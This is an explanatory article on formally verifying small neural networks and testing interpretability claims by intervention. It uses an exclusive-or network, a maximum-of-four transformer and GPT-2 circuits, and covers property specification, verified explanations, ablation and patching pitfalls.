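# Formal verification of small neural networks as a complement to empirical interpretability

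## Small networks, formal guarantees and interventions

Formal verification of neural networks is the attempt to prove that a network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, and how, mostly by changing parts of the network on sample inputs and observing the output. The two approaches are rarely combined on large networks, because the methods of proof do not yet scale to them. On small networks, researchers can use both and check whether a proof and an experiment agree about the same few weights.

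### Units, layers and an exclusive-or network

A neural network consists of simple computing units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant called the *bias*, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its *activation* (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph is two straight lines joined at a corner. A network of such units is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs fall into finitely many regions and the output is a linear function of the input within each region.

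Units form layers, and the layers between input and output are called *hidden*. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. A network that chooses among several answers produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so a proof about which answer a network ranks first can use the logits and ignore the final softmax.

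Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that it cannot be computed by a single unit that outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is positive, and 0 otherwise. To output 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), the unit needs w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, so w1 + w2 + 2b must be positive. To output 0 on (0, 0) and (1, 1), it needs b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, so w1 + w2 + 2b cannot be positive, which is a contradiction. The proof rules out infinitely many settings of the weights, which testing individual settings could not do.

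Two hidden units are enough to get round the obstacle:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Jurafsky and Martin take this network from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Its weights are hand-picked, and there are nine numbers in it if one counts the biases that happen to be zero. (Their drawing puts a ReLU on the output as well, which changes nothing in the table below, since y is never negative there.) At the four corners of the unit square it gives:

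| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### A one-layer transformer

Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or, in some toy models, whole numbers. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector for the token's position. Each layer then adds its result to these vectors, and a final matrix turns the last vector at each position into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary.

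Information passes from one position to another only through *attention heads*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe heads this way in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and their main observation is that where a head reads from can be separated from what information it moves.

The *query-key* part, often called the QK circuit, determines which positions the head reads from. At a given reading position, the head scores that position and each earlier one by multiplying the query vector at the reading position with the key vector at the position being scored. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head is said to "attend to" the positions with large weights. The *output-value* part, often called the OV circuit, determines what the head takes from those positions. It transforms the vector at each position by two matrices, averages the results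 using the attention weights, and adds the average to the vector at the reading position.

In a transformer with one layer, and nothing in that layer but attention, both parts reduce to tables indexed by pairs of tokens, if one sets position aside. The query-key table holds the score for attending from one token to another; the output-value table holds the effect of attending to a token on each logit. A third table covers the *direct path*, which runs from the current token straight to the logits and bypasses the head. For fixed attention weights a₁, a₂ and so on, the logits are then a plain sum:

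logits = a₁·OV(token 1) + a₂·OV(token 2) + … + direct(current token)

All the nonlinearity sits in the attention weights.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer, one-head transformers, which are small enough to inspect in full, to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The trained models find the maximum by attending to it and copying it. The query-key part gives more weight to larger numbers, almost regardless of which number is at the reading position, and the output-value part mostly raises the logit of whichever number the head attends to.

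The separation causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues found in models trained on ordinary text. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because attending to "keep" has the same effect whichever word the head attends from. Researchers can find this kind of error by examining the weights, without first seeing it in a sample.

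### Guarantees, tests and interventions

A *formal guarantee* is a statement about a network, together with a proof that it holds for every input in a stated set, the *domain*. The table for the exclusive-or network gives one. The domain is the four corners of the square, the property is that y equals the exclusive-or of the inputs, and the proof is four small sums. The guarantee does not cover the other points of the square.

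A guarantee can also concern an average. Gross and colleagues prove statements of the form "for inputs drawn from this distribution, the expected score is at least b". If the score is accuracy and every sequence is equally likely, b is a lower limit on the fraction of sequences that the model gets right. The proof must account for any sequences the model gets wrong, but it need not identify them. Running the network on every input gives the exact figure but takes the most computation, while "at least 0% accurate" is true of any network and takes no computation to establish. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contrasts these two extremes and places the interesting proofs between them.

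Test accuracy, by contrast, is an estimate from a sample of inputs. If 1,000 random sequences of four numbers produce no errors, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. But there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 such sequences, so an error rate just under that bound would still mean about 50,000 failures. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample, and someone looking for failures will choose inputs differently.

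An *intervention* instead tests which parts of the network are responsible for what it does. The researcher runs the network, overwrites a component's activation, lets the rest of the computation proceed and compares the outputs. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. *Patching* substitutes some other value, often one recorded on a different input. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components claimed to produce a particular behaviour. To test the claim, the researcher ablates or patches everything outside the circuit and checks its *faithfulness*, which is how closely the result matches the full network. Usage varies, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses "patching" for all such replacements, including zeros and averages.

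Researchers usually run interventions on sampled inputs, so the results, like those of ordinary testing, may not hold for other inputs. Hadad and colleagues took circuits from image classifiers that had passed a sampled test and checked them over small continuous regions around the inputs. The circuits stayed faithful in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. A formal guarantee about outputs, however, may reveal nothing about what causes them. Calculating the output at each of the four corners proves that the exclusive-or network is correct there, but the same proof would work for a network whose weights nobody understood.

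Experiments can also prove some claims conclusively. A single input can refute a claim about all inputs, or prove that an input with a given property exists. In the preprint *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, the independent researcher Somani (2026) counts a connection in a circuit as necessary if deleting it changes the circuit's answer on at least one input in the domain. An ablation that finds one such input therefore proves that the connection is necessary.

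Researchers use a *verifier* to check claims about every input in a domain. This program takes a network, a domain and a property, and searches for a *counterexample*, an input in the domain that violates the property. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample.

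Many verifiers give up completeness for speed and sometimes return "unknown", which need not mean that anything is wrong with the network. Somani retrained a small transformer and tested whether slight disturbances to its last internal vector would change its answers. The verifier returned "unknown" on both of the model's tasks. For half of the inputs, a disturbance could push a normalisation step (a rescaling of activations inside the model) from one linear piece to another, and the proof method did not cover that change. Somani found no wrong answers. A version of the model trained without normalisation passed at every size of disturbance he tried.

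### What counts as compact

A *compact network* is a network, or a circuit extracted from one, small enough for a proof to account for every weight. In practice, this means feedforward networks with tens to thousands of units, transformers with thousands of weights, and circuits of a few components or connections inside larger networks.

| Object | Size | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or network | 3 units, 9 numbers | 4 corners |
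| Maximum-of-four transformer (Gross and colleagues) | 8,320 weights | 16,777,216 sequences |
| Small transformer that closes quotes and brackets (Somani) | about 8,000 weights; circuits of 3 and 6 connections | 128 inputs per task |
| Circuits in image classifiers (Hadad and colleagues) | on average about 5 to 66 neurons or filters, by dataset | continuous regions around sample images |
| Quote-closing circuit in a GPT-2-sized model (Somani) | 3 connections | 1,280 prompts |

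Somani's proofs in the last row apply to a modified variant of GPT-2, not the original model. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and its smallest version has 144 attention heads. Somani trained a variant with components that are easier to encode, removed its normalisation, replaced the attention that the circuit used with a short program, and proved his claims about the result.

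Small networks are easier to verify for two reasons. First, there are fewer cases to check. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n of them has at most 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and within each pattern the problem is linear. Exact answers are therefore possible in principle for any ReLU network, but computationally feasible only for small ones. Gross and colleagues faced a similar limit with transformers, and used sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length at which checking every input was still feasible. Second, a proof must account for every way the parts of a network can affect one another, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question, and a network with few parts has fewer such interactions. ARC regards this requirement as the basic problem with provable guarantees, since each incidental interaction adds an error term that the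 proof has to bound at its worst case.

Small networks also make experiments easier. Experimenters can ablate every component in turn and, if the input domain is finite, do so on every input and measure the error that sampling would have introduced. They can also look at the whole mechanism at once. The query-key and output-value tables of the maximum-of-four model have 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries each, whereas a single such table has about 2.5 billion entries in a one-layer model with the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens that Elhage and colleagues used.

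Findings about these small networks may not carry over to large models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), a paper on locating circuits automatically, observes that work on proofs and on certified circuits remains confined to small models because the techniques are hard to scale. It adds that such work certifies the behaviour of a model or of one circuit, but does not identify a unique true circuit. Two different circuits may both be certified for the same behaviour.

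### Two traditions

Program verification is older than circuit analysis. Computer scientists had long proved that programs meet their specifications, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues showed how to answer such questions exactly for ReLU networks. An annual competition now tests verifiers on standard benchmarks, and the most studied property is robustness, or whether a small change to an input can flip the answer. Circuit analysis developed separately. The Distill Circuits project tried to reverse-engineer image-recognition networks, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to transformers, comparing it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Around 2024 researchers began to combine verification with circuit analysis. Gross and colleagues objected that existing proofs about particular networks covered only small neighbourhoods of inputs, and that the computation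 existing methods required grew too fast. They argued that knowing how a network worked would let a proof skip most of the cases, and that the resulting bound would show how good the explanation was. ARC supported their project in the hope that a deep enough understanding of a network could help verify that it would not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, though it already thought proofs about large networks were unworkable as a long-term goal. Hadad and colleagues, who came from verification, later used an existing verifier to search for circuits, which they said nobody had done before.

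## Writing down a property that can be proved

A verifier needs an unambiguous question. The standard form puts one condition on the inputs, which sets the domain, and one on the outputs, which describes what must *not* happen. A counterexample is an input that meets the first condition and whose output meets the second. In the version that Hadad and colleagues use, the answer is "no" if a counterexample exists and "yes" if the property holds. Tools built on logic solvers report these outcomes as "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" respectively, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

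Take the exclusive-or network, and the claim that for every point of the unit square, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. As a query it reads:

input condition: 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

unsafe output: y < 0 or y > 1

To answer it by hand, let s = x1 + x2, which runs from 0 to 2. If s ≤ 1, then h2 is zero and y = s, which lies between 0 and 1. If s > 1, then y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which also lies between 0 and 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the square, and none of them meets both conditions, so the claim is true. If the square is enlarged so that each input runs from 0 to 1.1, the claim becomes false, because the output at (1.1, 1.1) is 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2.

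### Kinds of property

Local robustness fits on one line. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, a method for explaining image classifiers, write it as follows for an input x that the network assigns to class c:

f_c(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0 for every other class i and every x′ in Ω(x)

Here f_i is the logit of class i, and Ω(x) is the set of allowed variations of x. Usually Ω(x) contains every input whose coordinates each differ from x's by at most a small number ε.

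Global rules look more like an ordinary engineering specification. According to the Russian news report *Учёные ВМК МГУ предложили новый подход к формальной верификации нейросетевых моделей* (CNews), researchers at Moscow State University proved several such rules for a network that sets the weights of a noise-cancelling filter. One rule forbids zero weights when the noise is loud. Networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions have rules of the same kind.

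| Property | Form | Domain | Example | A violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | for every x′ near x, the decision is the same as at x | small region around one input | no change of up to 0.05 per pixel turns this 7 into another digit | a slightly altered 7 that the network reads as a 1 |
| Global input-output rule | for every x that satisfies A, the output satisfies B | large region | no zero filter weights at high noise | a loud noise that produces zero weights |
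| Invariance to irrelevant changes | for every related pair x and x′, the outputs are equal | pairs of inputs | swapping x1 and x2 leaves y unchanged | a point whose mirror image gives another y |
| Equivalence to a reference program | for every x, the network and the program agree | usually a finite list | y equals exclusive-or at the four corners | one corner where they differ |
| Lower bound on expected accuracy | the average score over x is at least b | probability distribution | the maximum-of-four transformer is right on at least a fraction b of sequences | no single input; the true average is below b |
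| Agreement of a circuit with its network | for every x, the two outputs differ by at most δ | finite list or region | a circuit tracks its image classifier around a sample image | an image where the gap exceeds δ |
| Necessity of a component | for some x, removing the component changes the answer | usually a finite list | removing h2 changes y at (1, 1) from 0 to 2 | the answer stays the same on every input |
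| Sufficient input features | for every x′ that agrees with x on the set S, the decision is the same | region around one input, with S fixed | these pixels alone settle that the digit is a 7 | an image with the same pixels in S and a different decision |

Most rows fit the standard form with little or no rewriting. If a property compares two computations, they can be combined into one larger network, with a difference in their outputs defined as unsafe. Expected accuracy does not fit, because no single input can refute a claim about an average. Necessity reverses the form, because refuting it requires a search of the entire domain rather than a single counterexample.

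### Input features that suffice for a decision

The property in the last row of the table has its own literature, much of it by Shahaf Bassan, Guy Katz and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. For an input x, a set S of its features is *sufficient* if every allowed input that agrees with x on S gets the same decision as x. Researchers with a background in logic call such a set an *abductive explanation*.

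Suppose the exclusive-or network answers 1 whenever y is at least ½. At the input (1, 0), y = 1, so the answer is 1. If x1 stays at 1 while x2 ranges from 0 to 1, then y = 1 − x2, which falls to 0, and the answer changes to 0. If x2 stays at 0 while x1 varies instead, then y = x1, which can also fall to 0. Neither feature alone guarantees the answer, so the explanation has to contain both, as one would hope, since knowing one input of an exclusive-or gives no information about the result.

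The explanation depends on the allowed range as much as on the network. If each input may move by at most 0.4 and must stay in the square, s is between 0.6 and 1.4 and y never drops below 0.6, so the empty set is sufficient. With a limit of 0.6, the explanation needs both features again.

The full set of features is always sufficient, so the interesting explanations are small. A sufficient set is *subset-minimal* if removing any feature breaks the guarantee, and *cardinally minimal* if no sufficient set has fewer features. The usual search starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, the verifier checks whether the decision still holds in all cases. If it doesn't, the search fixes that feature again. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) points out that the queries in such a search all concern the same network and input and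 differ only in which features are fixed. A single pass gives a subset-minimal set, because freeing more features can only create more ways for the decision to change.

Boumazouza and colleagues show that testing every feature separately and freeing all those that pass is unsound, since two features can each be irrelevant alone and critical together. The inputs of the exclusive-or network behave this way at the centre of the square, where y = 1. If either input moves alone by up to 0.4, y stays at 0.6 or above, but if both rise by 0.4, s reaches 1.8 and y drops to 0.2.

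The order of the search also affects the size of the result. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study networks for which the best order is computable. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The model answers "yes" if the score is at least 0. Suppose the score is 5, and four features could lower it by at most 4, 1, 2 and 2. A search that frees them in that order can free only the first two, because the score could then fall to 0. The other two stay fixed, which gives a subset-minimal explanation with two features. A search that starts with the smallest drop frees the features worth 1, 2 and 2, leaving only one fixed. The method therefore bounds each small network's worst case just tightly enough to rank the features, then finds the cut-off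 by binary search. On a breast-cancer dataset, its explanations averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds, against 16.6 features and 635 seconds for a search that tried features one at a time in a fixed order. On a credit dataset, it took longer than the fixed-order search, 318 seconds against 146, but its explanations were about a third of the size.

Additive models gain this convenience by restricting what they can compute. They cannot compute exclusive-or, because the scores at (1, 0) and (0, 1) must add up to the same total as those at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Minsky and Papert's single unit fails for the same reason. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) let each small network read several features at once. They prove that finding the smallest explanation then becomes as hard as it is for networks in general, even with a constant limit on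 how many features each network reads. The search has to determine whether there is a small set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and under standard assumptions no polynomial number of calls to a verifier is enough.

They offer two ways around this. If the features fall into small groups that interact only internally, each group can be treated as a single feature, which makes it feasible again to find the smallest explanation. Otherwise, one can use a stricter test than necessary, in which a feature shared by several small networks can take a different value in each. In their example, two networks share one feature. As that feature changes, one gives −2 or 3 and the other 3 or −2, so the true total is always 1. With separate values the total could be −4, so the stricter test rejects an explanation that is in fact sufficient. Any explanation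 that passes the test is still sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. On each of nine tabular datasets, the grouped method found smaller explanations than two one-at-a-time searches. On a German credit dataset, for example, it used 31% of the features, against 55% and 66%. The stricter test found smaller explanations than both searches on only four of the nine datasets.

Images have hundreds of features, which makes these explanations slow to compute. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network and track the error, so that any set of features sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If they cannot determine from the small network whether a feature is needed, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. This cut the time per image by 36% to 56% on three datasets.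 FAME instead computes linear bounds on the network's outputs. The bounds give each pixel a worst-case contribution, much like the drops in an additive model, and the method frees batches of pixels whose contributions fit within the margin. An exact verifier then checks the remaining pixels. Compared with VeriX+, the previous best method, FAME shrank explanations from 280 to 224 pixels and from 160 to 114 on two classifiers of handwritten digits. On one traffic-sign network, explanations grew from 313 to 333 pixels but took 9 seconds instead of 56.

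Even these explanations fix between 15% and 29% of a digit image's 784 pixels, which is a lot to read as a reason. They are this large partly because of the verifier. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, note that when a verifier runs out of time on a feature, the usual search has to keep that feature fixed. In their nine-feature example, the explanation contained one feature that flipped the answer when changed and two that were included because of timeouts. They propose labelling features as invariant, counterfactual (the verifier found a change that flips the answer) or unknown, and to keep letting the unknown ones vary in later queries. In the example, this method found three counterfactual features and left one unknown.

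Sampling is much faster than verification, but most of the explanations it produces fail when a verifier checks them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* tested Anchors, a popular sampling method, on 100 images per dataset. Anchors took about half a second per digit, compared with two minutes for the verified method, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of a set of small photographs. This test is slightly stricter than Anchors' goal, which is to find sets that are sufficient with high probability. The additive models give a cleaner test because the experimenters kept the same search and replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Only 31% and 25% of the resulting explanations on two credit datasets passed verification. Sampling can miss a dip between two sample points, even on a curve with just one input.

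### Choosing the domain and the output

Someone writing a property has to choose its domain first. A finite list of inputs is the easiest to defend and to check, but the proof covers only those inputs. A continuous region covers infinitely many inputs, but often the wrong ones. For example, a box around an image of a digit contains many noisy images that no camera would produce, and leaves out the same digit moved two pixels to the left.

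A property defined over a distribution allows exceptions, which are not always acceptable. A proof of 99% accuracy on the maximum-of-four task would still hold if all the wrong sequences involved the same number. In explanations, however, allowing exceptions can be useful. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report a common complaint that absolute guarantees make explanations too large to be informative. A probabilistic guarantee instead fixes the features in a set S, draws the rest at random, and requires the decision to stay the same with probability at least δ.

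Under this relaxation, adding a feature to an explanation can make it worse, so the one-at-a-time search no longer guarantees a minimal result. Suppose a unit outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, all four possible inputs are equally likely, and we want to explain its output at (0, 1). With nothing fixed, the unit outputs 1 with probability ¾. Fixing the first input at 0 lowers this probability to ½. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that this problem disappears if one averages over all inputs instead of explaining a single decision. When the distribution is a fixed dataset, finding a subset-minimal explanation of this global kind takes only polynomial time, even for neural networks.

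The property must also specify how to compare outputs. Somani compares only the candidate answers. For the quote-closing circuit, these are the single and double quotation marks, and the property requires the correct one to have the higher logit. It doesn't constrain the rest of the vocabulary, so a circuit could satisfy it while giving the word "the" a higher logit than either mark. Hadad and colleagues compare whole output vectors and allow a gap of up to δ. If no logit moves by more than δ and the leading answer is ahead by more than 2δ, the circuit and the network pick the same answer. With a larger δ, they can pick different answers even when the property holds.

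Proofs usually treat weights as exact real or rational numbers, but computers round. In standard double precision, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. Somani's proofs are about an exact rational copy of each circuit. He also runs the ordinary software on every input to check that the copy behaves like the original.

### When a list of cases is already a proof

A small finite domain can be checked without a verifier. Somani's small transformer has 128 possible inputs per task, and he acknowledges that running all of them proves that a circuit matches its reference program. Encoding the same claim for a solver mainly tests the encoding. He credits the solver with finding the inputs that prove each connection necessary, but running every input could find those too. The solver is useful for the robustness claim, which covers every disturbance of an internal vector up to a given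 size, because each input has infinitely many such disturbances.

A finite list of inputs can also be too long to check one by one. For example, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images of 28 × 28 black or white pixels. A solver, or a person working by hand, can cover such a domain by grouping inputs that the network treats alike, as the two cases for s did above.

### Proved, but not what was meant

The exclusive-or network satisfies 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, but so does a network that outputs ½ for every input. Robustness has the same weakness, since a classifier that labels every image a 7 is perfectly robust. Both properties can be useful, but each needs to be paired with another that requires the correct output for at least some inputs.

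A narrow domain can be hard to notice, because a reader who sees only "verified" will probably imagine a wider one. Somani proved his quote-closing claims for a list of 1,280 prompts, and a solver found a counterexample outside that list. He keeps the counterexample on record to show the claim's limits, which is good practice. The choice of reference can also mislead. A circuit tuned to match a program on every input in the domain may have little to do with how the original model does the task. To support a claim about the model, a property has to compare the circuit with the model itself.

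Some desirable properties have no accepted formal statement. Verifying that a language model is honest would require an unsafe output condition that picks out dishonest answers. Whether an answer is dishonest depends on what the model takes to be true, and nobody knows how to write that as a condition on weights and activations. One can prove that the correct answer has the highest logit on 500 factual questions, but this shows accuracy rather than honesty, because an honest model that is mistaken about one of the questions would fail, and a model that deceives people about anything else could pass.

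## Testing a mechanism by intervention

Researchers must propose a circuit before anyone can prove that it matches the network. They usually find one by experiment, following much the same steps in a language model as in a toy model.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

The most studied example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2023 in the smallest version of GPT-2. Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model continues with "Mary". The procedure goes like this:

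1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it. Here the number is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averages about 3.5 on sentences of this kind, so the model considers the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.
2. Write contrasting inputs that leave the rest of the task alone. Wang and colleagues filled the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and there is no right answer.
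3. Ablate or patch one component at a time and record how far the logit difference moves.
4. Drop the components or connections that made little difference. An automated method called ACDC does this by working backwards from the output and ablating each connection in turn.
5. Measure the faithfulness of the remaining circuit, preferably on sentences that played no part in the search.

The usual score for the last step, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, define it, is:

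faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (logit difference of the full model)

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87%. In their account, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it.

Patching can also restore a behaviour instead of destroying it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores one component's activation from that run and inserts it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are. Restoring a behaviour is a looser test of a whole circuit than destroying it, because the restored signal can also reach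 the output through connections outside the circuit.

### Removing one unit from the exclusive-or network

In the exclusive-or network, y = h1 − 2·h2, and h2 is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other corners. Its average over the corners is therefore ¼. The two common ablations give:

| Input | y, normal | y, with h2 set to 0 | y, with h2 set to ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | ½ |
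| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1½ |

Zeroing h2 changes nothing at three of the four corners, so someone who tested only those three would conclude that the unit is useless. Setting h2 to its average changes all four outputs, including the three where h2 contributed nothing. The measured effect also depends on how the output is scored. If the network answers 1 whenever y is at least ½, both ablations produce exactly one wrong answer, at (1, 1), although setting h2 to its average leaves y exactly at the threshold for two of the right answers.

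### Matching a network to an algorithm

An ablation can show that a unit matters without showing what it computes. For that, researchers propose an algorithm and check whether the network's internal variables behave like the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues developed this idea in 2021 under the name *causal abstraction*. One candidate for the exclusive-or network is:

A = x1 or x2

B = x1 and x2

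answer = A and not B

The proposal matches A with h1 and B with h2. An *interchange intervention* tests this match by running the network on a base input while giving one unit the value it has on a source input. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping B leaves A at 1 and sets B to 1, so the algorithm outputs 0. In the network, y becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which is below ½, so the network also outputs 0. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the fraction of such swaps on which the network and algorithm agree. If they agree on every possible swap, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

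There are 12 ordered pairs of different corners, and for h2 all 12 swaps agree, but only because of the threshold. If y itself had to equal the algorithm's 0 or 1, the six swaps that change h2 would all fail.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a claim by swapping values that should be interchangeable if the claim is true. If h2 carries only "x1 and x2", then replacing its value at (0, 0) with its value at (0, 1) or (1, 0) should leave y unchanged, and it does. If the claim were instead that h2 carries x1, then replacing its value at (1, 1) with its value at (1, 0) should also leave y unchanged. That swap sets y to 2, a wrong answer, which refutes the claim. The full method treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues describe the method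 as often intractable.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into any faithfulness score, including whether to cut components or single connections, what value to substitute, and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

They then rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit. When they cut connections instead of whole components, at the positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favor of the right name was larger in the circuit alone than in the full model. This result is awkward because this version of the test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Ablating at every position lowered the score, and so did patching from single contrasting sentences instead of their average. The score also depended on whether they averaged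 before or after dividing. For example, if two sentences have logit differences of 4 and 0.5 in the full model, and 2 and 1 in the circuit, dividing the averages gives 67%, while averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Scores also varied greatly between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

Averages and patches from similar inputs have an advantage over zero ablation because they keep activations closer to normal. Zero is an arbitrary value for most activations and can push a model into states it never normally reaches. Miller and colleagues also think that some of the variation in results between ablations is legitimate, because different ablations define different tasks. A test with zero ablation covers the machinery GPT-2 uses to determine that a name should come next. A test with averages leaves that machinery out, because the averages come from contrasting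 sentences that also call for a name.

Miller and colleagues tested this reading on tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a known program. In one of these models, a certain connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection therefore breaks the model, but replacing its value with the value from another input has no effect. An earlier comparison had counted this connection as part of the true circuit but tested search methods that rely on such replacement, known as patching, so the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues also used patching to define the true circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

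### Misleading directions

Networks often represent a feature along a direction that mixes many units, so researchers also patch single directions. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains a direction until patching it changes the output in the desired way.

Makelov and colleagues show how patching along a direction can mislead, using a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. Unit a equals x but does not affect the output, unit b is 0 for every input, and unit c equals x. The output is 2b + c. If we run the network on input 1 and patch in the activations from input 5 along an equal mix of a and b, the patch splits the difference of 4 in a equally between the two units, so a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 0 to 2. The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced c, but only because the patch activated b, which is otherwise always 0.

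Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, in a feedforward layer (the part of a transformer layer that follows the attention heads) that seemed to contribute little to Wang and colleagues' circuit. Patching the whole layer between sentences with the names in opposite orders increased the logit difference by 8%, slightly helping the right answer, while patching along one DAS direction reduced it by 46.7%. At least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions cannot affect anything later in the model, and when they removed that part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The same removal had a much smaller effect on a direction learned in the running vector to which each layer adds its result, where the reduction went from 140.7% to 127.5%.

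Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group behind DAS, dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same check to unit c, which both sides agree carries the signal. After they remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so c would fail the check too. They get 1.8 because they leave the remaining direction at less than unit length. At unit length the patch gives 5 again, but so does the corresponding patch for the mix of a and b, so the check cannot be used to distinguish the misleading direction from c in this network.

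Wu and colleagues also object that the learned direction flipped GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, and that a component that consistently halves the logit difference therefore matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a simpler control, comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. If a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the other way. On a movie-review task, a DAS direction in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, moved the output three times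 as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from rewarding a larger effect to matching the effect of the full replacement. By this standard, the effect of even the better of Makelov and colleagues' two directions is inflated, since its 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% they got by patching the whole vector. It may still be the right direction, but the extra 17 points are not evidence that it is.

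### Backup components

Ablation can also miss a component that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues (2023) that when one component of a large language model is ablated, normally inactive components later in the model can take over its work. The exclusive-or network needs only one more unit to behave this way:

h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1 − h2)

y = h1 − 2·h2 − 2·h3

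Normally h3 is zero everywhere in the unit square. Zeroing h2 makes h3 take exactly the values h2 would have had, and no output changes.

The null result correctly shows that this network can do without h2. But without intervention, h2 produces the right answer at (1, 1). Testing all four corners doesn't reveal this, because it proves that h2 is unnecessary in the sense that Somani uses for connections. Ablating h2 and h3 together exposes h3 as the backup, and so does ablating h2 while holding h3 at its normal value. Both interventions set y to 2 at (1, 1).

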